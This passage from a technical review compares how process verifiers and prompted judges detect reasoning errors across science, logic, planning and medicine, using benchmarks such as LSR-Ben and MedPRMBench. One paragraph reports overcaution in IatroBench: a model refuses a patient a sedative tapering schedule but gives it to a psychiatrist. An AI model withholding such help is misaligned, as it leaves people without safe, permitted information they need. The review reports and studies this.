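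Three annotators looked for the first flawed step in each chain, classified the error and explained it. Those who labelled science chains had degrees in the subject. If the annotators disagreed, they read each other's explanations and could revise their labels in two further rounds. Sun and colleagues kept a chain only if at least two annotators agreed in the end, and discarded about 15% overall. The share of chains on which all three agreed ranged from 72% (mixed logic) to 92% (induction). They agreed less often on flawed chains than on sound ones; in physics, for example, they agreed on 79.9% of flawed chains and 93.4% of sound ones.

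The table gives first-error F1 for some of the 13 process verifiers and 11 prompted judges. The science column is an average over four subjects, and the logic column is an average over five.

| Model | *ProcessBench* | Science | Logic | All nine subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (verifier) | 73.5% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (verifier) | 78.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
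| VersaPRM, 8B (verifier for many subjects) | 51.5% | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (judge) | 52.6% | 23.9% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 59.3% | 32.5% | 36.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (judge) | 72.7% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash (judge) | 83.4% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 63.8% |

The judges answered without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised GPT-5.5 to 58.9% but Gemini-3.8-flash only to 64.4%.

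Part of the drop from *ProcessBench* occurs because LSR-Ben is harder. Its chains average 13.7 steps instead of 7.1, and all 11 judges also scored 20 to 30 points lower on it. But the four verifiers that did best on *ProcessBench* lost 41 to 49 points. This extra loss, about 20 points on average, roughly measures how much of their skill is specific to mathematics.

The gap between the best verifier and the best judge is harder to interpret, because the models differ in size, age and training. Most of the verifiers have 7 or 8 billion parameters and build on models from 2024 or earlier, while the best judges are much newer, and several are far larger. The two closest comparisons give opposite results. Llama-3.3-70B scored 15 points lower on LSR-Ben than the best verifier, which is about as old and as large. Qwen3-8B scored 8 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is older and about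 the same size, although Qwen3-8B did much worse on *ProcessBench*. Neither pair shares a base model, so the benchmark doesn't show how a current model would do after training as a verifier.

### Which errors the verifiers miss

The annotators' classification shows which errors cause the most trouble. A knowledge error comes from a false belief about the subject, while a factual error contradicts the question. In the cable example, misreading the 3% limit as 1% is a factual error, which a verifier can catch by comparing the step with the question. Leaving out the return conductor is closer to a knowledge error, because the verifier has to know how a circuit works to notice it.

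The next table shows averages on the flawed chains for the four best verifiers and the four best judges. "Missed" means the model approved the first error and every step before it. "False alarm" means it flagged a sound step before reaching the error.

| First error | Verifiers: missed | Verifiers: false alarm | Judges: missed | Judges: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.2% | 14.1% | 28.9% | 23.8% |
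| Factual | 51.2% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Calculation | 54.7% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Logic | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 30.0% |
| All, including others | 52.7% | 22.7% | 26.6% | 28.6% |

The verifiers missed knowledge errors most often. They correctly located 19% of them, compared with 47% for the judges. The judges had the most trouble with calculations.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges tend to flag too much and verifiers too little. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, with false alarms on 31% of sound chains, averaged over the nine subjects, but Gemini-3.8-flash does not. It raised false alarms on 13%, fewer than the 18% for the verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Gemini also located the first error in 51% of flawed chains, compared with 27% for the verifier. The best judge therefore distinguishes sound steps from flawed ones better than the verifier does, rather than simply setting a stricter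 standard.

### Three obstacles to transfer

A verifier can fail on a new subject because it lacks knowledge, because it has never judged that style of reasoning, or because its decision threshold no longer fits.

The high miss rate for knowledge errors is the best evidence that the verifiers lack subject knowledge. A verifier cannot tell that a stated property of an enzyme is false just by following the argument carefully.

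Abduction is a good test of how verifiers handle an unfamiliar style of reasoning, because the annotators found no knowledge errors in those chains. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the first error in only 4.5% of the flawed chains, compared with 58.0% for Gemini-3.8-flash. The Qwen verifier also accepted 83.2% of the sound chains, so it approved most of the chains it was given.

The threshold is the score below which a step counts as wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a verifier scores sound steps in mathematics around 0.95 and flawed ones around 0.30. If it scores sound steps in biology around 0.90 and flawed ones around 0.65, it still ranks them correctly but accepts every error. This hardly affects best-of-N, which only compares scores, but someone checking a single piece of advice gets no warning of an error.

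Some remedies take more work than others. Setting a new threshold might need only a few dozen labelled chains from the new subject, but an unfamiliar style requires new training data, and missing knowledge may require another base model or a way to look things up.

### Step labels from many subjects

*VersaPRM* trains a verifier on more subjects. It first trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on PRM800K, then continues training it on the machine-labelled MMLU-Pro chains that Lee and colleagues later reused.

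The developers estimate that about 75% of the whole dataset is labelled correctly. When they checked 90 chains by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "all correct" labels and 70% of the others. The labelling model was given the right answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps, so the method still needs an answer key to produce step labels. Without the answer and definitions, agreement on the "all correct" chains fell to 7%.

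The table shows how much the verifier improved on majority vote before and after the additional training. The comparison used weighted voting over 16 chains, with at most 150 questions per subject.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain before (points) | Gain after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 35.9% | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
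| Biology | 75.4% | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Health | 63.4% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| All fourteen | 57.2% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The verifier improved in every subject, even with noisy labels. But it had trained on all of these subjects, so the gains show that labels from a subject are useful, not that the verifier carries over to new subjects.

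Two further experiments are more informative about transfer. In the first, the developers trained one verifier on the mathematics chains alone and another on an equally large random mixture of subjects. The mixed-subject verifier did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the benefit isn't just familiarity with the exam format. In the second, they repeated the full training with a base model specialised in mathematics and got worse results. They attribute this to the model's limited general knowledge, which the new labels could not supply.

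LSR-Ben, an outside benchmark, includes logic chains unlike anything in VersaPRM's training data. VersaPRM scored 37.2% on them, compared with 25.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In science it led by only about 3 points, mostly because of biology, where it scored 44.3% against 22.9%. It did worse than the mathematics verifier in physics and chemistry, although it had trained on both. The comparison favours VersaPRM, because Sun and colleagues used 40 labelled chains to choose a separate threshold for it in each subject, while the Qwen verifiers kept their original threshold.

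The science results have another problem, since both projects drew their questions from MMLU-Pro. VersaPRM trained on 5,750 of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions, and its developers excluded only those in their own test set. Sun and colleagues don't report avoiding these training questions, and unless they did, many probably appear in LSR-Ben too. LSR-Ben's reasoning chains are new, so VersaPRM would have trained on the questions but not on the mistakes in those chains. Any overlap would inflate its science scores, so its weak results in physics and chemistry would be even weaker without it. Overlap can't explain the lead in logic, where the questions come from other datasets.

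### Step labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generate exact step labels from planning problems. In one type of problem, for example, a ferry that holds a single car has to take several cars to their destinations. The problem defines a starting state, a goal and the actions that each state allows, so a program can judge any action:

1. The program samples several actions in the current state, including impossible ones.
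2. A planner, which is guaranteed to find a shortest plan if one exists, determines how each action affects the route to the goal.
3. A fixed rule turns this into a label, and a template turns the action into a sentence.
4. The program carries out the best action and repeats the process until it reaches the goal.

| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Impossible, such as loading a second car | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
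| Forces a later return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

This method, which uses a planner and no language model, produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems of eleven types. Only the label 0 marks a step that breaks a rule, and the other labels measure progress. The scale therefore mixes rule-following with progress, as rollouts also do, though here the planner calculates progress exactly.

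A verifier's skill depends strongly on the style of reasoning it was trained on. Pisano and Navigli kept one type of planning problem out of training, in which an agent has to switch off lights in rooms connected by doors that break after use. Training on the other planning problems carried over almost completely to this type, raising Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's first-error F1 on it from 17.3% to 90.3%. But a verifier trained only on planning, which scored 84.0% on the same test, averaged just 18.4% on *ProcessBench*, which contains ordinary written reasoning.

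Pisano and Navigli therefore combined planning data with existing mathematics data. They tested the combination on MR-Ben, a benchmark with marked errors in several subjects. The table shows results averaged over biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic. Each cell gives the result without planning data first, then the result with it.

| Mathematics data or verifier | First error found | Sound chains accepted | First-error F1 |
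|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd*, Qwen 7B | 2.4% → 10.6% | 98.4% → 87.3% | 4.6% → 18.4% |
| PRM800K, Qwen 7B | 18.9% → 26.4% | 54.3% → 48.2% | 27.6% → 33.5% |
| PRM800K, Llama 8B | 15.8% → 25.8% | 75.9% → 59.9% | 25.9% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 17.9% → 21.4% | 75.9% → 66.2% | 28.2% → 31.8% |

F1 rose in every row, although the combined training sets in the first three rows were also twice as large as the mathematics data alone. In 100 examples, Pisano and Navigli found that the verifiers had become better at detecting when a chain sets up the problem wrongly, for instance by making an invalid assumption. They suggest that the verifiers improved by learning to check whether an action's preconditions hold. The missing return conductor is this kind of mistake, so the finding would matter for technical advice if it held in a larger sample.

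Sun and colleagues also tested the version built on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On LSR-Ben, planning data raised its score by only 2.3 points, to 28.8%. Deduction, which one might expect to benefit most, improved from 22.2% to 23.9%.

### When the threshold no longer fits

In every row of the MR-Ben table, the verifier found more errors but also rejected more sound chains. A stricter threshold has the same two effects, so some of the gain might have been available without new training data. When a verifier finds few errors, this trade can raise first-error F1, because F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound chains and depends mostly on the smaller one. With Llama, accuracy rose 10 points on flawed chains and fell 16 on sound ones, so the simple average fell from 45.9% to 42.9% even though F1 rose by almost 10 points. Other results show real improvement. In biology, for example,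 the Qwen verifier trained on PRM800K did slightly better on both flawed and sound chains.

No single correction to the threshold would work for every subject, because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepts too many unsound chains in abduction and rejects too many sound ones in induction. It accepted only 30.5% of sound chains in induction, where the questions involve artificial rules for transforming lists of numbers, compared with between 83% and 94% in the other eight LSR-Ben subjects.

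Choosing a separate threshold for each subject isn't always enough. With a threshold chosen specifically for deduction, VersaPRM accepted 10.5% of the sound chains and found the first error in 12.3% of the flawed ones. Forty chains may be too few to choose a threshold well, but such low figures for both sound and flawed chains suggest that the scores hardly separate sound steps from flawed ones. Testing a verifier on a few dozen labelled chains is still worthwhile before relying on it in a new subject, since the test would at least expose failures this severe.

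### Whether generative verifiers transfer better

Writing a critique lets a verifier use its base model's knowledge of a subject, so generative verifiers might transfer better than verifiers that only give scores. LSR-Ben can't test this because none of its trained verifiers write critiques. Other studies mostly support the idea, but few isolate the effect of the critique.

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM and a discriminative verifier from the same base model only on mathematics, then tested both on other subjects. ThinkPRM selected better answers to physics questions from GPQA and was 4.5% ahead on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. However, only ThinkPRM had learned from a stronger model's critiques, and the tests measured answer selection, not error detection. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found an advantage for critiques on harder mathematics, not on another subject. Lee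 and colleagues found one on medical and legal exams, but their result has the same two limits as the ThinkPRM result.

The most tightly controlled experiment, in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), used verifiers that write no critiques. They were trained to judge whether a translation of a problem into formal logic is faithful, and all used the same 27-billion-parameter base model and the same training data. One gave the probability of "Yes" as the next word, and the others used an added output for scores, trained with step labels or outcome labels. The table shows the chance that a verifier scores a randomly chosen faithful translation above an unfaithful one, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

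| Test data | "Yes" probability | Step labels | Outcome labels | "Yes" probability, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 0.956 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.961 |
| FOLIO | 0.595 | 0.774 | 0.534 | 0.830 |
| ProofWriter | 0.831 | 0.774 | 0.560 | 0.842 |
| MALLS | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.509 | 0.925 |
| ProverQA | 0.822 | 0.588 | 0.528 | 0.964 |
| ProntoQA | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.535 | 0.915 |
| LogicNLI | 0.593 | 0.559 | 0.577 | 0.642 |

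The verifier in the last column had extra training on small deliberate changes to correct translations. The tests in unfamiliar styles use the same sort of changes, so the first column gives a fairer comparison. In that column, the "Yes" probability beat the step-label verifier on five of the six unfamiliar sets and lost clearly on FOLIO. It averaged 0.74, compared with 0.69, but fell much further from its result in the familiar style, so the experiment doesn't show that it carried over better.

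Much of the "Yes" probability's lead over the step scores may also come from judging the translation as a whole. On an earlier test in the familiar style, Singh and colleagues added an output that gave one score for the whole translation. It reached 0.920, compared with 0.983 for the "Yes" probability and at most 0.827 for the step scores. They didn't include this output in the tests on unfamiliar styles, where it would have been the most useful comparison. They also warn that large changes in style can shift the scores and make a threshold unreliable.

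*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a generative verifier trained only on mathematics. To judge each step, the verifier reads the earlier steps, its own verdicts on them and all the later steps. Its critique checks whether the step fits the earlier ones, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it helps answer the question and whether it is correct in itself. A larger model produced the initial training data by inserting errors into 80,000 solutions and writing analyses of them, and the verifier was then trained with reinforcement learning on difficult examples from PRM800K. Before the reinforcement learning, removing the later steps from the input lowered the verifier's F1 for finding the first error on *ProcessBench* from 72.3% to 56.3%.

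Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested GPRM on records of AI agents doing simulated household tasks, shopping online and answering research questions. The 14-billion-parameter version located the earliest critical error in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for AgentDebug, a method for this task that uses GPT-4.1, and 28% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these are weak baselines for late 2026.

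The 4-billion-parameter version picked the best of several responses 71% of the time in mathematics, 67% on MMLU-Pro, 65% on programming and 58% on GPQA. The comparison doesn't include a discriminative verifier with the same base model and training data, or an untrained Qwen3 model prompted as a judge, so the transfer could come from the critiques, from access to the whole chain or from the base model. Reading the whole chain raised the token count by 72% when the verifier guided a generator step by step, because every candidate step first needed a full continuation. For finished advice, where the later steps already exist, including them added only about 10%.

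## Medical reasoning: which errors verifiers catch and which they miss

*MedPRMBench* records the type of each error as well as its location, so it shows in more detail what verifiers miss in practical advice. Zheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter process verifier on the benchmark's own training split. It flags the first error in 92.3% of the flawed test chains but misses nearly half of the steps that skip a prerequisite. Language models inserted the benchmark's errors deliberately, and the severe errors that models make unprompted are mostly omissions.

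### How the benchmark gets its errors

The test set has 6,500 questions from seven existing collections. Each question comes with a sound reasoning chain and a flawed one, which gives 113,910 step labels. Experts wrote the original reasoning for 57% of the questions, and language models wrote the rest. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

A language model makes each flawed chain by rewriting a sound one to include up to three of 14 types of error. A program then compares the two versions and marks every changed or added step as wrong. The flawed chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

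After that, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the reasoning and the labels. For a blinded subset of 1,000 cases, two physicians worked independently and agreed on 84.7% of the step labels. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two physicians had a κ of 0.69, which means their agreement was 69% of the way from the implied chance level of about 51% to perfect agreement. Both saw the same proposed labels, which probably raised the figure, and the subset contained only expert-written chains.

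Three language models voted on each correction that a physician proposed. Zheng and colleagues dropped the 1,600 candidate cases in which the vote went against the physician. The remaining cases are probably clearer than average.

### An invented test result and a correct diagnosis

At step 5, one flawed chain in the test set invents a laboratory result for AFP (alpha-fetoprotein), a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Steps 8 and 9 rely on this invented result, but the chain still ends in the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma.

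An answer key would label this chain "correct", as it would chain C in the cable example. But a doctor who reads it may believe AFP was measured and leave out a test the patient needs. A process verifier can in principle catch the error at step 5, because the question contains no AFP result.

### The trained verifier and the prompted judges

The table shows results on the flawed chains.

| Model | PRMScore | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps accepted |
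|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier trained on the benchmark | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (judge) | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (judge) | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Med-PRM (earlier medical verifier) | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical model as judge) | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| QwQ-32B (judge) | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 prompted judges. It flagged slightly more wrong steps than the trained verifier did, so the verifier's 11-point lead comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. The verifier's base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 57.5 as a prompted judge, so training added 29 points.

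The lead over GPT-5.4 may overstate the difference in medical skill. An unchanged step that follows an inserted error keeps the label "correct" unless a physician changes it, even if the step now depends on the error. The verifier can learn this convention from its training data, but the judges' instructions don't include it. The response format also affects GPT-5.4's score. When Zheng and colleagues asked it for a validity score per step on a subset of 800 questions, its PRMScore was about 80.5.

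### Recall for each type of error

The next table shows how many of the wrong steps of each type the trained verifier flagged. A step can count under more than one type.

| What the flawed step does | Number of steps | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a number or calculation wrong | 904 | 97.5% |
| Dismisses valid alternatives | 691 | 96.8% |
| Follows a distraction | 1,034 | 95.5% |
| Adds something redundant | 2,880 | 94.6% |
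| Argues in a circle | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invents information | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Confidently contradicts the question | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Considers too few diagnoses | 2,135 | 84.9% |
| Applies knowledge to the wrong kind of patient | 1,264 | 81.0% |
| Gets the timing or order of events wrong | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradicts another step | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Omits a safety check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| Relies on false or outdated medical evidence | 7,248 | 67.2% |
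| Skips a prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4% |

The errors at the top of the table tend to add text that stands out. In one published example, the flawed chain includes a claim that a method is the "ONLY" acceptable one, in capitals. In another, a long sentence converts 3.5 mm into 3.5 cm.

Skipped prerequisites have the lowest recall, but false medical evidence causes far more misses because it is so common. It accounts for about 39% of all misses in the table, compared with 18% for skipped prerequisites and omitted safety checks together. This fits the finding from LSR-Ben that verifiers miss knowledge errors most often. (Med-PRM and Med-TIV, which the next section covers, use retrieved evidence to fill such gaps.)

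### Why omissions are hard to score

A missing step gets no score, so a process verifier can register the omission only by marking down some other step.

One of the prompts for inserting errors gives the example of a woman with a suspected blood clot in the lung who needs a CT scan with a contrast agent, which can damage the kidneys. Her last kidney test was three months ago. The sound reasoning chain includes repeating the test and checking for earlier reactions to contrast before the scan. The flawed chain moves directly to the scan on the grounds that she has no known allergies, so contrast is safe.

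The verifier can flag an error in this version, because a lack of known allergies doesn't make contrast safe. Without that sentence, the chain might state only that the scan needs contrast, that it will show whether there is a clot, and that a clot requires anticoagulants. Every step is then true, but the patient faces the same risk. A wiring plan has the same problem if it calculates the voltage drop correctly but never mentions a circuit breaker.

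A missing kidney test is also harder to catch when the verifier reads from left to right. After the first step, the test could still come in the second, so the verifier can't count its absence as an error until the chain reaches the decision to scan.

*MedPRMBench* appears to exclude silent omissions, which leave no trace in the remaining text. Its program marks only changed or added steps, and Zheng and colleagues discard a flawed chain if the program finds no such steps. A chain from which a model has simply deleted a step would therefore be discarded. The recall of 53.4% is for omissions that left a trace, and recall for silent ones is probably lower.

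Training on more examples of an error type helps verifiers catch it if the error leaves a trace in the reasoning chain. Zheng and colleagues compared verifiers trained with and without the chains that contain a given type of error, keeping the amount of data equal. Including chains with omitted safety checks raised recall for that type by 20.2 points, and including chains with skipped prerequisites raised it by 7.4 points for theirs. False alarms on sound chains rose by 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively. The PRMScore hardly changed in either case, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed both effects.

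### Checking an answer against a list

Detecting a silent omission requires knowing what a complete answer contains. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides this information for 100 cases based on real consultations in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. It lists 4,249 possible actions across these cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission.

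A language model matches each answer with the list. It agreed with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.78). Matching is therefore easier than making the list, which takes most of the expert work.

The models in this study made their errors unprompted. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The matching is strict and often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Even so, a verifier that detects only false statements would miss most of the severe errors.

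A judge's instructions can also cause it to miss omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 clinical scenarios, most of them designed to tempt models into withholding help. In one, a patient is running out of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 warned against stopping and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave the schedule when a psychiatrist asked about the same case.

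Two models then scored the omissions from 0 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 first went through a physician's checklist of critical actions, while Gemini 3 Flash used a general rubric. The checklist evaluation found some harm from omission in 551 responses, and Gemini gave 477 of them a score of zero. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini at least about as well as with each other, so Gringras attributes the missed harm to the rubric. The comparison doesn't settle which scores are right, because the physicians rated only seven of the responses that also had checklist scores. The model also affects the scores, since Anthropic's models gave higher omission scores than Google's even with identical rubrics.

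Requirements can also apply to a type of inference rather than a single case. Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, gave a prompted judge rules of this kind, for example that a claim about a treatment's effect needs a comparison group. They report that the judge flagged violations almost perfectly, but they tested it on only 80 items built from templates.

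### What physician review adds

Zheng and colleagues also trained the verifier on labels that no physician had reviewed. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training labels | PRMScore | Wrong steps flagged | Sound chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by physicians | 86.5 | 76.7% | 2.1% |
| Not reviewed | 84.8 | 70.1% | 5.6% |

Physician review of the training labels raised error recall and lowered the false alarm rate on sound chains, whereas changing the threshold can't improve both. Review may have helped partly because the program marks every changed step as wrong, even when the change is harmless, and physicians can correct those labels. Physicians also reviewed the test labels, so some of the gain may reflect shared labeling conventions instead of better medical judgment.

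### Transfer between medicine and mathematics

The medical verifier also works on mathematics to some extent, whereas verifiers trained on mathematics miss most medical errors.

| Verifier | *ProcessBench*, first-error F1 | *MedPRMBench*, PRMScore | Wrong medical steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, from Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 86.6 | 75.7% |
| Medical, from Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 87.2 | 81.1% |
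| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.1% | 62.7 | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5% | 43.3 | 4.7% |

The last verifier accepts nearly everything, and its PRMScore is close to the 38.5 that a verifier gets for accepting every step.

Zheng and colleagues call this transfer asymmetric, but the base model may explain much of it. The verifier built on Llama did best in medicine and worst in mathematics, although it learned from the same data. Sun and colleagues measured 59.3% on *ProcessBench* for Qwen3-8B as a prompted judge, higher than the 55.3% it reached after medical training. The setups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give little reason to think that medical training taught the model to check mathematics. Without that training, the same model scored at most 10.8% when it had to answer with only a plus or minus sign per step, so training may mainly have taught it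 to use that format.

The medical verifier flagged only 24.7% of the wrong steps in *PRMBench*, the mathematical benchmark from which *MedPRMBench* took most of its error types. It did worst on redundant steps and circular arguments, although it caught more than 90% of both in medicine. It may have learned less about what makes a step redundant or circular than about how the medical benchmark's models write such errors.

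### Errors that nobody inserted

The same procedure produced the training and test errors, so a verifier can score well by recognising patterns specific to that procedure. Two checks by Zheng and colleagues suggest this matters.

A simple classifier was trained on the words in a single step, without the question or the other steps. Given a wrong step and a sound step matched in length and position, it ranked them correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these words may reflect a real medical error, but the result shows that a verifier can partly distinguish wrong steps from sound ones without following the argument.

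In the second test, they replaced each question with another from the same source and left the chains unchanged. A chain about a tumour makes little sense as an answer to a question about a rash, so a verifier that compares the steps with the question should now reject many more of them. The trained verifier gave the same verdict on 96.7% of the steps. Even for steps that apply knowledge to the wrong kind of patient, 96.6% of the verdicts stayed the same. The verifier can judge some errors from the chain alone, such as a false fact or a contradiction between steps. But it probably doesn't check whether an AFP result in the chain appears in the question, so it could miss an invented one that reads naturally.

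The verifier flagged 81.3% of the wrong steps in chains based on expert writing, but 69.1% in those based on model-written reasoning. The lower figure is more relevant to checking a model's advice.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a test on naturally occurring errors is still missing. The physicians found mistakes in the original, supposedly sound reasoning in 12.2% of their review records, and in 17.7% of those for expert-written chains. The published data include the physicians' annotations, which other researchers could try to use as part of the material for such a test.

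The closest evidence on unprompted errors comes from general models that review advice. Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's recommendations and found that this could reduce harm only if the final reviewer was strong. Teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work. The reviewers rewrote the advice instead of giving a verdict, so the study doesn't show how many errors they would have flagged.

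### What a flag or a pass means

The meaning of a verdict depends on how much of the advice is flawed to begin with. Let π be that share, r the error recall by chain and f the false alarm rate by chain. Then

flawed share of flagged advice = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

flawed share of passed advice = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

On *MedPRMBench*, the trained verifier flags the first error in 92.3% of flawed chains, so r, the share of flawed chains it flags, is at least 92.3%. The share of sound chains it flags, f, is 2.0%. At these rates, if 50 out of 1,000 pieces of advice are flawed, the verifier flags 46 of them and 19 sound ones. About 71% of its flags are then correct, and 4 of the 935 pieces it passes are flawed.

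The table compares these rates with two less favourable assumptions. The second pair of rows assumes that four out of five flawed answers contain a single omission. The verifier catches 53.4% of these and catches the other flawed answers at the benchmark rate, which gives an r of 61%. The third pair assumes an r of 50% and an f of 15%, close to what the best prompted judge achieved on the science and logic chains of LSR-Ben, where the errors occurred naturally.

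| Assumed rates | Advice that is flawed | Flawed share of flagged | Flawed share of passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (r = 92.3%, f = 2%) | 5% | 71% | 0.4% |
| Benchmark | 30% | 95% | 3.3% |
| Mostly omissions (r = 61%, f = 2%) | 5% | 62% | 2.0% |
| Mostly omissions | 30% | 93% | 15% |
| Errors nobody inserted (r = 50%, f = 15%) | 5% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Errors nobody inserted | 30% | 59% | 20% |

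The two starting shares roughly span the range that Wu and colleagues found for severe errors. The share with any error would be higher. The benchmark rates probably overstate how well verifiers would perform on ordinary advice, partly because a chain with three wrong steps gives a verifier three chances to flag something.

Under the benchmark rates, a pass is strong evidence, since it cuts the risk of a flaw to about a tenth of its starting level. Under the last assumption, a pass lowers the risk only from 5% to 3% or from 30% to 20%, which is too little to replace a check by a professional. With a starting risk of 5%, nearly six out of seven flags would also be false alarms. Discarding flagged advice can also be harmful. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases that Wu and colleagues studied, a higher rate than for following any of the models.

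## Verifiers that look up evidence or run calculations

A verifier that is given only the text of the advice can compare the steps with each other and with the question. To check anything else, such as a drug's side effects, a statute or the resistance of a conductor, it relies on what its base model learned in training. This is a weak point, since trained verifiers missed knowledge errors most often on LSR-Ben. Some verifiers therefore search documents or run programs before they judge. The table shows how each method would handle mistakes in the cable example.

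| Mistake in the advice | Looking up a source | Recalculating the step |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 4.61 ohm per km, the figure for 4 mm², for the 2.5 mm² cable | Catches it with a table of conductors | Misses it, because 4.4 V follows from that figure |
| Multiplies 118.6 V per km by 0.06 km and gets 5.1 V | Misses it | Catches it, because the product is 7.1 V |
| Counts 30 m of conductor instead of 60 m | Catches it if the source gives the formula for a two-conductor circuit | Misses it if the program also uses 30 m |
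| Never mentions a circuit breaker | Catches it if the verifier finds a list of requirements | Misses it |

In every row, the verifier still has to decide what to look up or which numbers to enter, as with GenPRM's programs.

### One search before judging

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built a process verifier that reads medical documents along with the question and the chain. A retriever searches once, using the question and one chain as its query. The system places up to 3,072 tokens of retrieved text before the question. The verifier, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then scores every step in one pass, and the chain's score is its lowest step score.

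To label the steps, Yun and colleagues also gave the documents to a larger language model, along with the question and the right answer, and it marked each step as correct or wrong. They chose this method to avoid the labelling errors that rollouts produce. The whole dataset cost less than $20.

Weighted voting with Med-PRM averaged 73.5% across seven medical question sets, compared with 71.1% for MedS3, an earlier medical process verifier that uses rollout labels and no documents. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator on chains that Med-PRM scored highly, so the verifier may not account for the whole difference.

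At test time, Med-PRM searches only once, with a query that contains one randomly chosen chain. The documents it retrieves may not cover a claim that appears only in another chain, and the verifier cannot search again. Med-PRM can also be far too strict outside its own tests, as it was on *MedPRMBench*, where Zheng and colleagues used it without tuning its threshold.

### Searching while judging

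Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier that can search repeatedly. Their system, Med-TIV, works in a cycle:

1. The verifier reads the question and the chain and starts to write an analysis.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query. A retriever adds the three best matches from about 24 million snippets of research abstracts and medical textbooks.
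3. The verifier continues its analysis with the new text. It then searches again or gives a verdict, 1 for a chain without errors and 0 for any other.

Med-TIV is a generative outcome verifier with a search tool. In the published example, a man with bladder cancer hears ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy, and the question is how the drug responsible works. The reasoning chain attributes the ringing to taxanes, which stabilise parts of the cell's skeleton. The verifier states that doctors usually treat this cancer with cisplatin, searches for cisplatin's side effects and finds hearing damage among them. Cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA, so the verifier rejects the chain.

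The decisive fact in this example, that cisplatin is the usual drug, came from the model's memory, and the search only confirmed it. A verifier that had not learned to associate cisplatin with bladder cancer would have had no reason to search for it. The model also reached its verdict by solving the question itself and comparing answers, without identifying which step of the chain was wrong.

Training uses reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

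reward = correctness × format

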